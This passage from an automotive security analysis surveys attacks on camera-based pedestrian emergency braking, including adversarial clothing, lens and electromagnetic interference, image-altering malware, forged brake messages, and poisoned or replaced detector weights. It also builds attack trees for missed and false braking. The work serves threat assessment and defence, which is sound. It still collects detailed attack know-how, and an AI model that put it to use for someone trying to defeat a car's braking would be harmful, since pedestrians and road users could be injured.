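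Outside the laboratory, the main difficulty is aiming. Suppose the attacker stands 3 metres beside the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h. When the car is 20 metres away, its camera moves sideways across the attacker's line of sight at about 2 metres per second. A stationary beam 10 cm wide, centred on the lens, would no longer hit it after about 24 milliseconds, which is less than one frame. The attacker therefore needs equipment that tracks the camera. *GhostImage* reports that earlier researchers have shown such tracking to be possible.

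Image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Colour cameras usually have a filter against it, so the team should check how much the filter lets through. (The cold patches that Hu and Shi (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Curves*, hide in clothing work only against thermal cameras, which the example car does not have.)

### Electromagnetic interference

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the connection between the image sensor and the processor, whose wires pick up radio waves even though they weren't designed as antennas. The sensor sends the picture row by row. When interference corrupts a row, the receiver in the test camera discards it and writes the next one in its place. Rows that measure red and green alternate with rows that measure blue and green, so one lost row makes the processor assign the wrong colours to the rows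 that follow. The picture then shows coloured stripes. In one recording, less than 1% of the data was missing.

Jiang and colleagues produced such stripes on eight off-the-shelf cameras, in their original housings, from up to 30 cm away. A single stripe misled object detectors in up to 98.5% of cases. This figure counts any object that vanished, appeared or changed class, so it is not the probability of missing a particular pedestrian.

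In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found interference that tints the picture without losing any rows. They placed an antenna about 5 cm from the camera's cable and recorded 93 street scenes from a screen. Four small YOLO detectors lost between 22% and 29% of their recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds. DETR lost 6%, and Faster R-CNN lost 1%. The objects included vehicles and traffic lights as well as people, so the loss for pedestrians alone may differ. It is also unclear whether DETR and Faster R-CNN were less affected because of their design or their size.

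Liao and colleagues added simulated stripes to about three quarters of 10,000 driving-scene images and left the rest unchanged for comparison. In clear weather, the average precision of one model fell from 0.76 without stripes to 0.65 with one to six stripes and 0.25 with 13 to 20. They also compared simulated with real stripes on 100 other images and found no significant difference in the effect on detectors. This supports the simulation but does not prove that the effects are the same.

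Range severely limits electromagnetic signal injection. In a later laboratory study, *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the stripes disappeared when the antenna was 20 cm away. If the signal weakens with the square of the distance, as the study assumes, an attack from 15 metres needs 10,000 times the power of one from 15 cm, or 30 kilowatts instead of 3 watts. A directional antenna would need less power, but a small device hidden on a parked car is far more realistic. Jiang and colleagues built a miniature prototype for less than $40.

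The 2025 and 2026 studies both used a camera connected to a hobby computer. The results may not transfer to cars, which usually have better-shielded cables. But according to the 2026 study, complying with electromagnetic compatibility rules is not enough, because those rules deal with accidental interference.

An attacker's control over the picture also depends on the type of sensor. On CCD sensors, an older design, attackers can insert chosen shapes. The effects are harder to control on CMOS sensors, which most consumer cameras use. *SoK* (2026), a review of deliberate electromagnetic interference, urges researchers to move from collecting vulnerable devices to explaining the attacks in theory. Until such explanations are available, the manufacturer has to test its own camera.

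The attack can leave traces in the data. Lost rows produced error messages in the test computer's log, but the rainbow tint may not, since no rows are missing. Interference also disturbs the shaded pixels at the edge of many sensors, which should always read as nearly black. The check by Zhang and colleagues in 2026 got 2.7% of frames wrong on one sensor when the threshold was set to make the rates of false alarms and missed attacks equal. At 30 frames per second, that would mean a false alarm almost every second, so the car would need a stricter threshold or several suspicious frames in a row.

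### Sound and image stabilisation

Some cameras measure their own movement and shift the lens or the picture to compensate. Sound at the right pitch can make the motion sensor register false movement, and the compensation then blurs an otherwise sharp picture. The leading example is Poltergeist. According to Guesmi and colleagues, its designers first looked for the pitch at which the camera was most susceptible, then modelled the resulting blur and chose the sound that misled the detector most.

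*Giving AI a Headache* (2026) reports that low-pitched sound caused jitter, blur and skewed shapes in video. Detectors missed objects they had previously found, and in two examples they detected a person where there was only road or a traffic light. Missed detections and false braking are therefore both conceivable, but the examples do not show how long the effects would last from a moving car.

The attack on stabilisation fails if the camera has none. Front cameras in cars often have a fixed lens on a rigid mount, and a windscreen muffles outside sound. Low-pitched sound might still shake the mount. Engines and rough roads cause vibration at similar frequencies, so the SOTIF team may already have useful measurements.

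### Altering images inside the car

An attacker with access to the electronics can change the image data directly. Jiang and colleagues mention researchers who connected their own hardware to the image lines, which normally requires dismantling the camera. Zhou and colleagues used malicious software that alters each frame before the neural network receives it. They targeted adaptive cruise control, so their results concern the distance to a vehicle ahead, not to pedestrians.

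They assume that the attacker knows the control software, for instance from reverse-engineering a rented car of the same type, and can read and change live images. In their experiments, the malware arrived through a malicious update to OpenPilot. When the car is close to the vehicle ahead and approaching it, the malware slightly changes the part of the image that shows this vehicle, so that the vehicle seems farther away and the cruise control accelerates.

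Zhou and colleagues connected OpenPilot to the CARLA simulator and ran each attack 1,000 times over four scenarios, with the car starting at 97 km/h. An attack succeeded if the car hit the vehicle ahead.

| Attack | Safeguards | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image changes at critical moments | None | 100% |
| Optimised image changes at random moments | None | 3.5% |
| Random image changes at critical moments | None | 0.7% |
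| Optimised image changes at critical moments | Driver and command limits, with AEB off or using the altered images | 82.6% |
| Optimised image changes at critical moments | Driver, command limits and AEB with its own unaltered camera | 48.7% |
| Altered control command | Driver and command limits, with AEB off | 81.9% |
| Altered control command | Driver, command limits and AEB | 20.3% |

AEB made no difference when it relied on the same altered images, because it received the same false distance as the cruise control. It helped much more when the attacker altered the control command, because its input was still correct. With a separate camera, AEB intervened in every run, but too late in nearly half of them. A separate camera might work better for pedestrian AEB, because hiding a pedestrian does not also make the car accelerate.

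The driver model is fairly favourable to the attacker because the simulated driver takes 2.5 seconds to react and notices changes to the displayed camera picture only above a set strength. As Zhou and colleagues made the driver more sensitive to these changes, the attack's success rate fell from 82.6% to 20.4% and then to zero. But in a car that does not display the front camera's picture, even a very attentive driver could not notice the changes.

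They also tried the attack on a real Lexus, using a model car made of plastic pipe with a picture of a car's rear end. The Lexus hit it even though AEB was active, and the warning came only 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision. Combining radar and camera data did not prevent collisions in their tests either. One likely reason is that the fusion software takes a weighted average, so a false camera distance still shifts the result. This is another reason to record exactly how the software in variant B combines data from the two sensors.

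### Forged messages on the vehicle network

Berdich and Groza examine attacks on the messages sent after the system detects a pedestrian. Their simulated attacker blocks a share of the brake requests, or replaces them with random values or with old requests for no braking. The table gives the speed at which the car hits the child.

| Attack on the brake request | 20–25% of messages | 50% | 70–75% |
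|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed request for no braking | No collision | 26 km/h | 42 km/h |
| Random values | 44 km/h | 51 km/h | 57 km/h |
| Blocked messages | No collision | 9 km/h | 32 km/h |

Oddly, random values do more harm than requests for no braking. Perhaps some of the random values were commands to accelerate, or the simulation handles abrupt changes poorly. The results show that the brake request needs protection, but they are a weak basis for ranking the three attacks.

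Berdich and Groza also test attackers who try to avoid an intrusion detector. The detector keeps a running sum,

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*y*ₖ − *y*′ₖ| − *b*),

where *y*ₖ is the reported value, *y*′ₖ is the value expected from other signals, and *b* is the error it tolerates. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. Attackers who stayed below the threshold caused no collision by changing the distance, but those who changed the brake request caused collisions at 23 to 48 km/h.

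This is partly because the detector tolerates an error of 6 metres per second squared, more than half of full braking, and derives the expected value from the car's actual deceleration. If a forged message commands no braking, the car does not slow down, and the message matches the expected value. The driver-assistance computer could detect that the car is not braking as requested, but, as Berdich and Groza point out, the brake controller still could not identify the genuine message.

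From this analysis, they derive cybersecurity goals for the brake request:

- Authentication or the detection of sudden changes protects it against random values.
- Authentication with a timestamp or counter protects it against replayed messages.
- Authentication protects it against small, deliberate deviations.
- The system detects blocked messages and recovers the signal.

A short counter soon repeats, and an old message can then pass as new. When one forged message in 16 got through, as with a four-bit counter, forged messages with random values still caused a collision at 39 km/h. When one in 256 got through, as with an eight-bit counter, no attack caused a collision. Berdich and Groza still recommend a longer counter, because an attacker who records the order of messages could defeat an eight-bit one.

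Their entry points for forged messages include the diagnostic connector and the cellular interface, both rated highly feasible, and USB, rated medium. They rate the feasibility of malware, added hardware and corrupted updates as low. They rate manipulation of what the sensors pick up as at least medium, but link it only to two damage scenarios, both of which concern missing data. A deceived camera more often delivers a wrong object than no data, so this attack path should be assigned mainly to the integrity of the object list.

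### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can also tamper with the detector before it goes into a car. Cao and colleagues list data poisoning, backdoors and model extraction among the threats to driving systems. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training images or their labels. Crude poisoning makes the detector worse overall, which the supplier's tests will probably reveal.

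A backdoor, or hidden trigger, is harder to find because the detector behaves normally until a particular mark appears in the image. It then gives the output that the attacker trained into it. For example, some training images might show people with a certain emblem on their clothing, but without the label "pedestrian". The network is trained to reproduce the labels, so it may learn not to detect people with this emblem as pedestrians.

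If none of the supplier's test images contains the emblem, the test score does not measure how the detector responds to people who wear it, and adding more ordinary test images does not help. A missing label also looks like a common labelling mistake, so someone who finds the manipulated images may still not recognise an attack.

Unlike an adversarial patch, the trigger can be an ordinary object that the attacker chooses in advance. The attacker needs access to the training data months or years before the attack, but does not need to search for a weakness in the finished detector. The trigger must also remain visible at braking distance, and later retraining with clean images may weaken its effect.

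None of the experiments described here tested a poisoned pedestrian detector in a car. The mechanism is plausible, but the team has to rate the attack using what it knows about the supplier's data and access controls rather than a measured success rate.

### Stolen or replaced weights and the supply chain

An attacker can copy the detector's weights from the supplier's computers or from a second-hand control unit. In model extraction, the attacker instead queries the detector many times and trains a copy on its outputs.

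Replacing the model's weights affects detection directly, while stealing them only helps an attacker prepare other attacks. Someone with workshop access might replace the weights in one car, but someone who controls the update server and can sign software might replace them in every car of that type. Signature checks do not protect against a model that was poisoned during the supplier's training, because a digital signature only shows that the file came from the holder of the signing key and has not changed since.

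The number of companies involved makes this harder to control. Berdich and Groza write that the software of a single control unit can reach 8 million lines and involve 8 to 11 companies. A detector may also involve image collectors, labelling contractors and the publisher of a pretrained network. Berdich and Groza rate vulnerabilities from the development process as low because they consider that process mature. That argument is weaker for training data if the supplier reviews code carefully but only spot-checks labels.

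Zhou and colleagues also warn that an attacker with remote access could change the update settings so that the car no longer receives the repair. A manufacturer therefore needs to know whether each car has installed an update, not just that the server offered it.

### Entry points compared

Zhou and colleagues distinguish malware, which can affect a whole fleet, from wireless and physical attacks on single vehicles. The table extends that comparison to the other entry points. Most of its entries on the traces an attack leaves are judgements based on how the attack works. Several of these traces exist only if the car or supplier keeps the relevant records.

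| Entry point | Access required | Vehicles affected at once | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film on lens or windscreen | Touching the car, or access to camera production | One, or a production batch | The film, and the same marks in every frame |
| Light into the lens | Line of sight and accurate aim | Usually one | Bright or distorted frames, nothing on the car |
| Electromagnetic interference | A transmitter within about 30 cm in published tests | One | A hidden device, transmission errors, disturbed shaded pixels |
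| Sound | A loud source near a susceptible camera | One or a few | Blurred or skewed frames |
| Hardware on the image link | Dismantling part of the car or camera | One | Added hardware or damaged seals |
| Forged network messages | A diagnostic connector or a compromised control unit | One, or many if they share a remote weakness | Conflicting messages, possibly a plugged-in device |
| Malware that alters images | Remote access or a compromised update | One to a whole fleet | Changed software, unless the malware removes itself |
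| Poisoned training data | Access to images, labels or a pretrained network | Every car with that model | Manipulated images or labels in the supplier's archive |
| Replaced weights | Workshop access, or control of updates and signing | One to a whole fleet | A file that differs from the supplier's approved version |
| Stolen weights | One control unit, the supplier's systems, or many queries | None directly | Possibly access logs, nothing on other cars |

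## Testing whether a missed detection becomes a missed braking

A fooled detector harms a road user only if the car then brakes late, brakes when nobody is there or fails to brake. Most studies do not test how the car brakes. The benchmark by Lian and colleagues contains more than 8,000 evaluations, all of which score the detector's output on single images. Whether such an error matters in a car depends on the tracker, any radar and the braking distance.

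### What counts as a hidden pedestrian

Studies usually count a detection as correct if the area shared by the reported box and the true one is at least half the total area they cover. A patch can therefore count as successful when it only splits one box into several or shrinks it to the upper body. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show images in which average precision falls almost to zero although every person still has a box. They argue that a car would also brake for these partly detected pedestrians, so they count a success only if no reported box touches the person. By that measure, their own patch had a success rate of at most 52% on detectors they had not used to create it.

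The overlap required to count a detection can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the garment's pattern does. Against YOLOv2, Huang and colleagues recorded a success rate of 17% for a plain white garment when the required overlap was 0.5, and 99% when it was 0.9.

The stricter measure also has faults for emergency braking. A box that covers only the upper body can still make the car overestimate the distance and brake late. The measure also counts an image as a success if the patch hides any one person in it. If each image shows five people and the patch has an independent 20% chance of hiding each one, that happens in 67% of images.

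### Track confirmation and track persistence

A tracker normally confirms a track only after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of two self-driving software packages and one research tracker. Baidu's Apollo needs four detections and allows six misses, Autoware.AI needs three and allows five, and the research tracker needs four and allows 40.

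Suppose the example car's tracker needs three consecutive detections. Let *p* be the chance that the detector finds the pedestrian in a frame despite the attack, and *q* = 1 − *p*. If frames are independent of each other, the chance *u*ₙ that no run of three detections has occurred after *n* frames is

*u*ₙ = *q u*ₙ₋₁ + *pq u*ₙ₋₂ + *p*²*q u*ₙ₋₃, with *u*₀ = *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 1.

The three terms cover sequences that begin with a miss, one detection then a miss, and two detections then a miss. The chance of confirmation is 1 − *u*ₙ. If a pedestrian is visible at 40 metres, the example car has about 80 frames at 40 km/h and 35 at 60 km/h.

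| Attack success per frame | Detection per frame | Confirmed within 80 frames | Confirmed within 35 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| 75% | 25% | 62% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | Over 99% | 94% |

On these assumptions, an attack that hides the pedestrian in half of all frames has almost no effect, while one that hides them in 90% nearly always prevents confirmation in time. If the tracker requires four detections instead of three, the figures in the middle row fall to 21% and 9%.

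The tracker can confirm a pedestrian but lose the track before the car has to brake. With a 25% chance of detection in each frame, a tracker that allows six misses keeps a confirmed track for an average of about 18 frames, or 0.6 seconds, and then needs an average of 84 more to confirm a new one. At 40 km/h, the car confirms the pedestrian at some point in 62% of approaches but has a live track at the last useful braking point in only about 18%. A tracker that allows 40 misses would practically never lose the track, so the two figures would be almost the same.

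The drawback of a long memory is that the car also keeps false pedestrians in memory for longer, along with pedestrians who have since stepped back onto the pavement.

### Streaks of misses and late confirmation

In real video, missed detections are correlated across consecutive frames. At 30 frames per second, the scene barely changes in the 33 milliseconds between frames, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in a certain pose and light will often miss them again in the next frame.

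Such streaks help the attacker when they last for a whole approach. Suppose an attack hides the pedestrian in every frame of half the approaches and in none of the frames of the other half. The success rate per frame is still 50%, but at 60 km/h the car confirms the pedestrian in only 50% of approaches, compared with 94% when frames are independent.

Short streaks can have the opposite effect, because detections cluster too. If detections and misses come in blocks of five frames, with one block in four detected on average, the car confirms the pedestrian within 35 frames in 87% of approaches instead of 33%. But if the tracker allows only six misses, it deletes the track when two blocks in a row are missed.

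An engineer therefore cannot determine from a per-frame average whether the car will brake. The length of each streak of misses and the distance at which it occurs are more informative. For example, a streak of 11 misses deletes a track with Apollo's settings, but not in a tracker that allows 40.

The car may also hit the pedestrian if the tracker confirms them late. In the example at 60 km/h with a 25% chance of detection, the tracker confirms the pedestrian one to eleven frames too late in about 8% of approaches. The car then brakes but still hits the pedestrian at 11 to 38 km/h.

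Even these speeds assume that the car can use a new track immediately. Three detections span only 67 milliseconds, during which someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 9 centimetres. A small error in the box's position can hide that movement, so the software may need more frames to predict whether the pedestrian will enter the car's path. At 60 km/h, the car travels another 56 centimetres during each extra frame.

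### Radar, lidar and attacks on fusion

A radar can make hiding a pedestrian harder or easier, depending on how the system combines its detections with the camera's. Suppose the radar in variant B detects the pedestrian in 80% of frames, independently of the camera, and the camera under attack does so in 25%. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the car detects the pedestrian in 85% of frames and will almost certainly confirm the track in time. If both sensors must agree in the same frame, the rate falls to 20%, and the chance of confirmation falls from 62% to 40% at 40 km/h and from 33% to 20% at 60 km/h. Many designs combine whole tracks instead of single frames, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

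It also matters whether the second sensor is independent. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated OpenPilot approaching another vehicle at 80 km/h. They added errors of 10 to 38 metres to the distance reported by the neural network. Every run ended in an accident when no safety function intervened. AEB prevented all 120 accidents when it had its own unaffected sensor, but only 23 when it received the same false distance.

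The perfect result depends on a very cautious AEB. It starts braking at 90% of full force when the time to collision falls below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8, which is 4.4 seconds at 60 km/h. The last useful braking point for the example car at that speed is 1.23 seconds before the collision, so a production system tuned to avoid false alarms would probably brake much later. Chen and colleagues also injected the errors directly, so their study shows the effects of a working patch but doesn't test whether a patch can cause those errors.

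An attacker can target two sensors at once. As a defence, Wang and colleagues suggest checking the camera's pedestrian detections against lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They add that this is not a fundamental defence and cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which describes an attack on driving software that combines the two sensors. The attack uses a specially shaped object because shape affects both the laser returns and the camera image, while a printed pattern mainly affects the image.

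The attack hides the object itself, so the car runs into it. It does not hide a person standing nearby, and the result does not transfer directly to variant B, which has a radar instead of a lidar. But it shows that having two sensors does not guarantee that an attack will fail. An analyst should examine whether one physical change could affect both sensors, and how hard it would be to make that change in something a pedestrian can wear.

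### From stop signs to pedestrians in simulation

The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues was, by their account, the first to measure how published attacks that hide objects affect a complete driving system. They focused on stop signs and chose five combinations of attack and detector that had performed well in earlier papers. They printed the signs at full size, placed them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They then measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

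They then used these rates in a simulator, which deleted detections of the stop sign at random with the probability measured at each distance. The rest of the driving system consisted of a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's movement changed what it detected next. The car drove at 40, 48 and 56 km/h, with ten runs for each speed and combination.

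None of the attacks made the car pass the stop line, although their success rates per image were as high as 71%. They worked mainly at long range, and the car still detected the sign in time to stop. In one case at 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and the detector found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

The 71% is YOLOv2's average miss rate over the nine distance bands. The same average for an ordinary stop sign is 66%, because YOLOv2 recognised no sign beyond 20 metres. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points.

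Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. They limited the optimisation to the distances that affect braking, from the point where the detector normally first finds the sign to the point where the car can no longer stop. They also weighted each apparent size of the sign by how often it occurs in the camera's frames. When the car moves at constant speed, this frequency falls with the square of the apparent size.

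The redesigned attacks made the car pass the stop line in about 70% of runs on average. Changing the weighting alone achieved 20%, and restricting the range alone achieved 28%. The per-image success rate of the attack on YOLOv2 rose only from 71% to 88% overall, but from 33% to 85% at the distances that mattered.

A car that brakes harder can start braking later and still stop in time, which helps against attacks that fail at short range. At a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, one of the original attacks made the car pass the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's, but it never did so at 6 metres per second squared. The finding of no violations therefore depends partly on how hard the car brakes.

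For pedestrians, the original attack already caused collisions. Wang and colleagues digitally placed the pattern from a published adversarial T-shirt on pedestrians in real video and again transferred the detection rates to the simulator. Each cell gives the collision rate for the original pattern first, then the rate for the redesigned one.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
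| 40 km/h | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 48 km/h | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 56 km/h | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

The averages are 47% and 82%. Anyone who cites this study as proof that published patches do not affect driving is therefore generalising from stop signs. However, the table has no runs without a pattern, and YOLOv2 could not find plain stop signs beyond 20 metres, so some of its collisions may be due to the detector's short range and not the T-shirt.

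At 40 km/h, the example car must start braking 10.2 metres from the pedestrian, so the results by distance are also useful. Between 10 and 15 metres, the original pattern hid the pedestrian from YOLOv5 in 17% of frames, and the redesigned one in 62%. The original would probably have little effect at that speed, but the redesigned one could be dangerous.

The simulation deletes each detection independently within a distance band, so it cannot reproduce the long streaks of missed detections that a real garment might cause and may understate the danger. The attackers also had full access to the detector, so the results are a poor guide to what an outsider could do.

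### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, but it does not show how many other cars the attack would have worked on.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, examined that question in four recent car models from major brands. They reproduced three published attacks, generated each using two substitute detectors, and drove the cars past the resulting stop and speed-limit signs at 8 km/h. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. This 6.7% success rate compares with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

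One likely reason is that the cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models still reacted to it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a false sign may only have to work once, briefly.

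Pedestrian AEB can't use the same kind of memory because people move, and a car that stored a pedestrian's position for a minute would brake for an empty road. But object trackers can keep an object in memory for up to about three seconds, slightly longer than the 80 frames in the example at 40 km/h. With such a tracker, one early confirmation could protect the pedestrian for the whole approach if the predicted path stays accurate.

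The low success rate is good evidence that results on research detectors do not transfer automatically to cars on sale. It is weaker evidence about any one combination, because an attack that fails in all three trials could still have a true success rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. The tests also covered only what the car displayed, at walking or jogging speed.

Evidence on pedestrian braking in production cars is limited. The Tesla that stopped for a projected figure was running Autopilot, and the projection needed no computed pattern. The reflective strips in the IIHS tests did affect emergency braking, but nobody had designed them as an attack. None of the patch studies described so far tested whether a production car's AEB would still brake for a pedestrian in an adversarial garment.

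### Recent tests with pedestrians and driving software

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) caused false stops in the CARLA simulator using pedestrians whose clothing carried a disguised pattern that a detector takes for a stop sign. A single patterned pedestrian affected the detector but never stopped the car in ten runs. Two stationary pedestrians, each wearing half of a larger pattern, did not stop it either. When the two walked along with the slow-moving car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in up to 50% of runs.

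This supports the view that an error must persist before it affects driving. It does not show a weakness in pedestrian AEB, which is not meant to brake for stop signs. The ten failures are also consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

In the same paper, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues criticise an earlier simulated attack in which a patterned pedestrian stands still in the middle of the road and the car speeds up and hits them. They consider this position unrealistic because it gives the camera an unusually large and steady view of the pattern. Their criticism is reasonable for general driving, but AEB exists to handle a person in the car's path.

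*Off the Rails* (2026) tests planners that turn camera images directly into a driving path, without a separate list of objects. A patch with a random texture had a 100% attack success rate on one planner but did not change its collision rate. A computed patch had a 100% success rate on all four planners and raised the collision rate of two of them from 16.7% to 33.3%. These percentages look like two and four cases out of twelve, so the increase could amount to only two extra cases.

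### Evidence to require before calling an attack successful

An engineer who receives a claim that a pattern defeats the example car should ask for the following.

- *A result for the vehicle.* The report should give the impact speed, or the speed lost through false braking, for a stated approach speed. It should come from the car's own detector, confidence threshold, tracker settings and fusion rule.
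- *Comparison runs.* The same approaches are necessary with ordinary clothing and with a random pattern. Otherwise, the claim may include pedestrians whom the car would have hit anyway.
- *A record of every frame with its distance.* This shows whether the misses form streaks and whether they occur while the car can still stop.
- *A realistic approach.* The car has to move at AEB speeds towards a pedestrian who walks, turns and is partly out of view at times. A test with a stationary camera cannot replace this.
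- *Enough runs.* To claim with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds in less than 5% of attempts, a team needs 59 runs without a success. Three successes out of three show only that the true rate is probably above 37%.
- *The attacker's knowledge.* A result with the car's own weights does not show what someone with a substitute detector can do.

To limit cost and danger, the team can test in stages, first playing recorded or altered video through the production software, then running a closed-loop simulation, and finally driving at a soft dummy on a closed track. Replayed video does not capture how braking changes the camera's view, but the team can use it to check quickly whether the tracker loses the pedestrian.

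If the only test results for an attack come from images, the TARA should record that the attack affects the detector and that its effect on braking is unknown. It would be wrong to treat the attack as a proven cause of collisions or to dismiss it because nobody has tested it on a whole car.

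## Building the attack tree

An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, called the root, and splits it into smaller steps until assessors can judge how hard each step is. The steps that aren't split further are the leaves. An OR node requires any one of its steps, while an AND node requires all of them. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou et al., 2023) traces such trees back to 1991, when Weiss drew one for obtaining administrator rights on a Unix computer. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig et al., 2022) also uses a sequential AND for steps that must happen in a fixed order.

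The example car needs two trees, because missed braking and false braking require opposite errors. In the tree for missed braking, "does not brake" includes braking too late. The driver's failure to brake is recorded as a condition outside that tree.

### The tree for missed braking

The tree first splits into entry points, which the team can take from the trust boundaries in the item definition. Each branch continues until its steps are specific enough to rate. Single letters mark parts that several branches share, and the steps for those parts appear once at the end.

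```
M   AEB does not brake for a pedestrian [OR]
    M1  Through the scene in front of the camera [AND]
        M1.1  Prepare a way to hide the pedestrian [OR]
              Buy reflective clothing
              Copy a published pattern
              Compute a pattern on a substitute detector
              Compute a pattern on the car's detector [AND, in order]
                  W
                  Compute the pattern
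              Make a crowded picture that slows the detector
        M1.2  Place it in view [OR]
              Have the pedestrian wear it
              Fix it to something beside the crossing
        L
        R   (variant B, if either sensor can trigger braking)
    M2  Through the camera's optics or wiring [AND]
        M2.1  Disturb the picture [OR]
              Stick a film on the windscreen
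              Aim a light at the lens and track the car
              Hide a transmitter close to the camera
        L
        R   (as in M1)
    M3  Through the electronics inside the car [OR]
        M3.1  Falsify the images [AND]
              I
              Alter them so that the detector misses the pedestrian
              L
              R   (as in M1)
        M3.2  Stop the brake request [AND]
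              N
              Suppress the request [OR]
                  Block it
                  Replace it with a forged one
              L
    M4  Through the detector's development or updates [OR]
        M4.1  Use a hidden trigger [AND, in order]
              Slip manipulated images into the training data
              Put the trigger on the pedestrian
              L
              R   (as in M1)
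        M4.2  Install altered weights or settings [AND]
              Get them accepted by the car [OR]
                  Use workshop access to one car
                  Take over the signed updates
              L
              R   (as in M1)
    M5  Through the radar (variant B, if both sensors must agree) [AND]
        R
        L

L   Keep detection, or the brake request, down through the
    braking window [OR]
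        Refine and test the attack until it lasts on an open road
        Refine and test it where the pedestrian appears late
R   Defeat the radar [OR]
        Weaken the pedestrian's radar echo
        Interfere with the radar's signal
        Falsify the radar's messages on its CAN bus
W   Obtain the detector or a close copy [OR]
        Read the weights from a second-hand control unit
        Copy them from the supplier's computers
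        Train a copy on the detector's answers to many queries
I   Reach the images [OR]
        Fit hardware to the image cable
        Install malware on the driver-assistance computer
N   Get onto the brake controller's CAN bus [OR]
        Use the diagnostic connector
        Take over another control unit
```

M1 is an AND node because its steps cannot replace one another. A computed pattern has no effect until it is in the camera's view, and the attack still fails if the detector recovers in time for the car to stop. Each AND node multiplies the alternatives below it. M1.1 has seven ways to prepare, M1.2 has two ways to place the result, and L has two kinds of location, which makes 28 combinations in variant A. If variant B needs R as well, there are 84. The team can remove the few that make no sense, such as fixing reflective clothing to a van.

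### How long the braking window lasts

Step L has to include a length, which depends on the damage scenario above the root. The table gives this length for the example car at 60 km/h, counted from the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision.

| Damage scenario | How long braking must be delayed |
|---|---|
| Late braking, collision at 28 km/h | 6 frames |
| Late braking, collision at 38 km/h | 11 frames |
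| No braking, collision at 60 km/h | About 28 frames |

The attack must also keep the tracker from having a confirmed pedestrian when this count starts. L distinguishes two kinds of location because the tracker has far fewer frames to confirm a pedestrian who is hidden behind a parked van until late.

L is also worded as work that the attacker does, "Refine and test the attack until it lasts", so that an assessor can estimate how long it takes and what it costs. An assessor cannot say what equipment is needed for a result such as "The detector misses the pedestrian for 28 frames".

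### Where the radar belongs

The fusion rule determines which version of the tree applies, and it has opposite effects on the two roots. Drawing it as an OR node would be a mistake, because attackers cannot choose how the manufacturer combined the sensors.

| Fusion rule in variant B | To prevent braking | To cause false braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor can trigger braking | Defeat camera and radar | Deceive one of them |
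| Both sensors must agree | Defeat one of them | Deceive camera and radar |

M3.2 has no radar step under either rule, because the computer sends the brake request after combining the sensor data. The radar therefore offers no protection against an attacker on the bus that carries the request.

### The tree for false braking

```
F   AEB brakes for no one [OR]
    F1  Through the scene in front of the camera [AND]
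        F1.1  Show the camera a person [OR]
              Project a figure onto the road
              Put a figure on a screen or poster
              Set up a cardboard figure
        F1.2  Choose a spot where the car seems about to hit it
        C
        E   (variant B, if both sensors must agree)
    F2  Through the camera's optics or wiring [AND]
        Disturb the picture so that a person seems to appear [OR]
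              Aim a shaped light at the lens
              Hide a transmitter close to the camera
        C
        E   (as in F1)
    F3  Through the electronics inside the car [OR]
        F3.1  Falsify the images [AND]
              I
              Insert a person
              C
              E   (as in F1)
        F3.2  Forge a brake request [AND]
              N
              Send the request
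              C
    F4  Through the detector's development or updates [AND, in order]
        Train the detector to report a chosen object as a person
        Put that object in the car's path
        C
        E   (as in F1)
    F5  Through the radar (variant B, if either sensor can trigger) [AND]
        E
        C

C   Keep the deception going long enough to cause harm
E   Make the radar report an object [OR]
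        Set up something that reflects radar waves
        Interfere with the radar's signal
        Falsify the radar's messages on its CAN bus
```

Step C also needs a minimum duration. The deception must last at least until the tracker confirms a pedestrian, for example six frames. Stopping from 60 km/h then takes about another 1.9 seconds, or 56 frames. If the car releases the brakes as soon as the false pedestrian disappears, the attacker has to keep up the deception for most of that time. If the car always completes the stop, the first six frames are enough. The team should ask the brake engineers which is true before rating C.

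The attack tree ends with the car braking. A rear-end collision also requires another vehicle to be following closely, which an attacker can arrange by choosing a busy road. Unger and colleagues draw outcomes such as this collision as separate nodes above the attacker's goal, so one goal can lead to several damage scenarios with different impact ratings.

### Working down from the goal and up from known weaknesses

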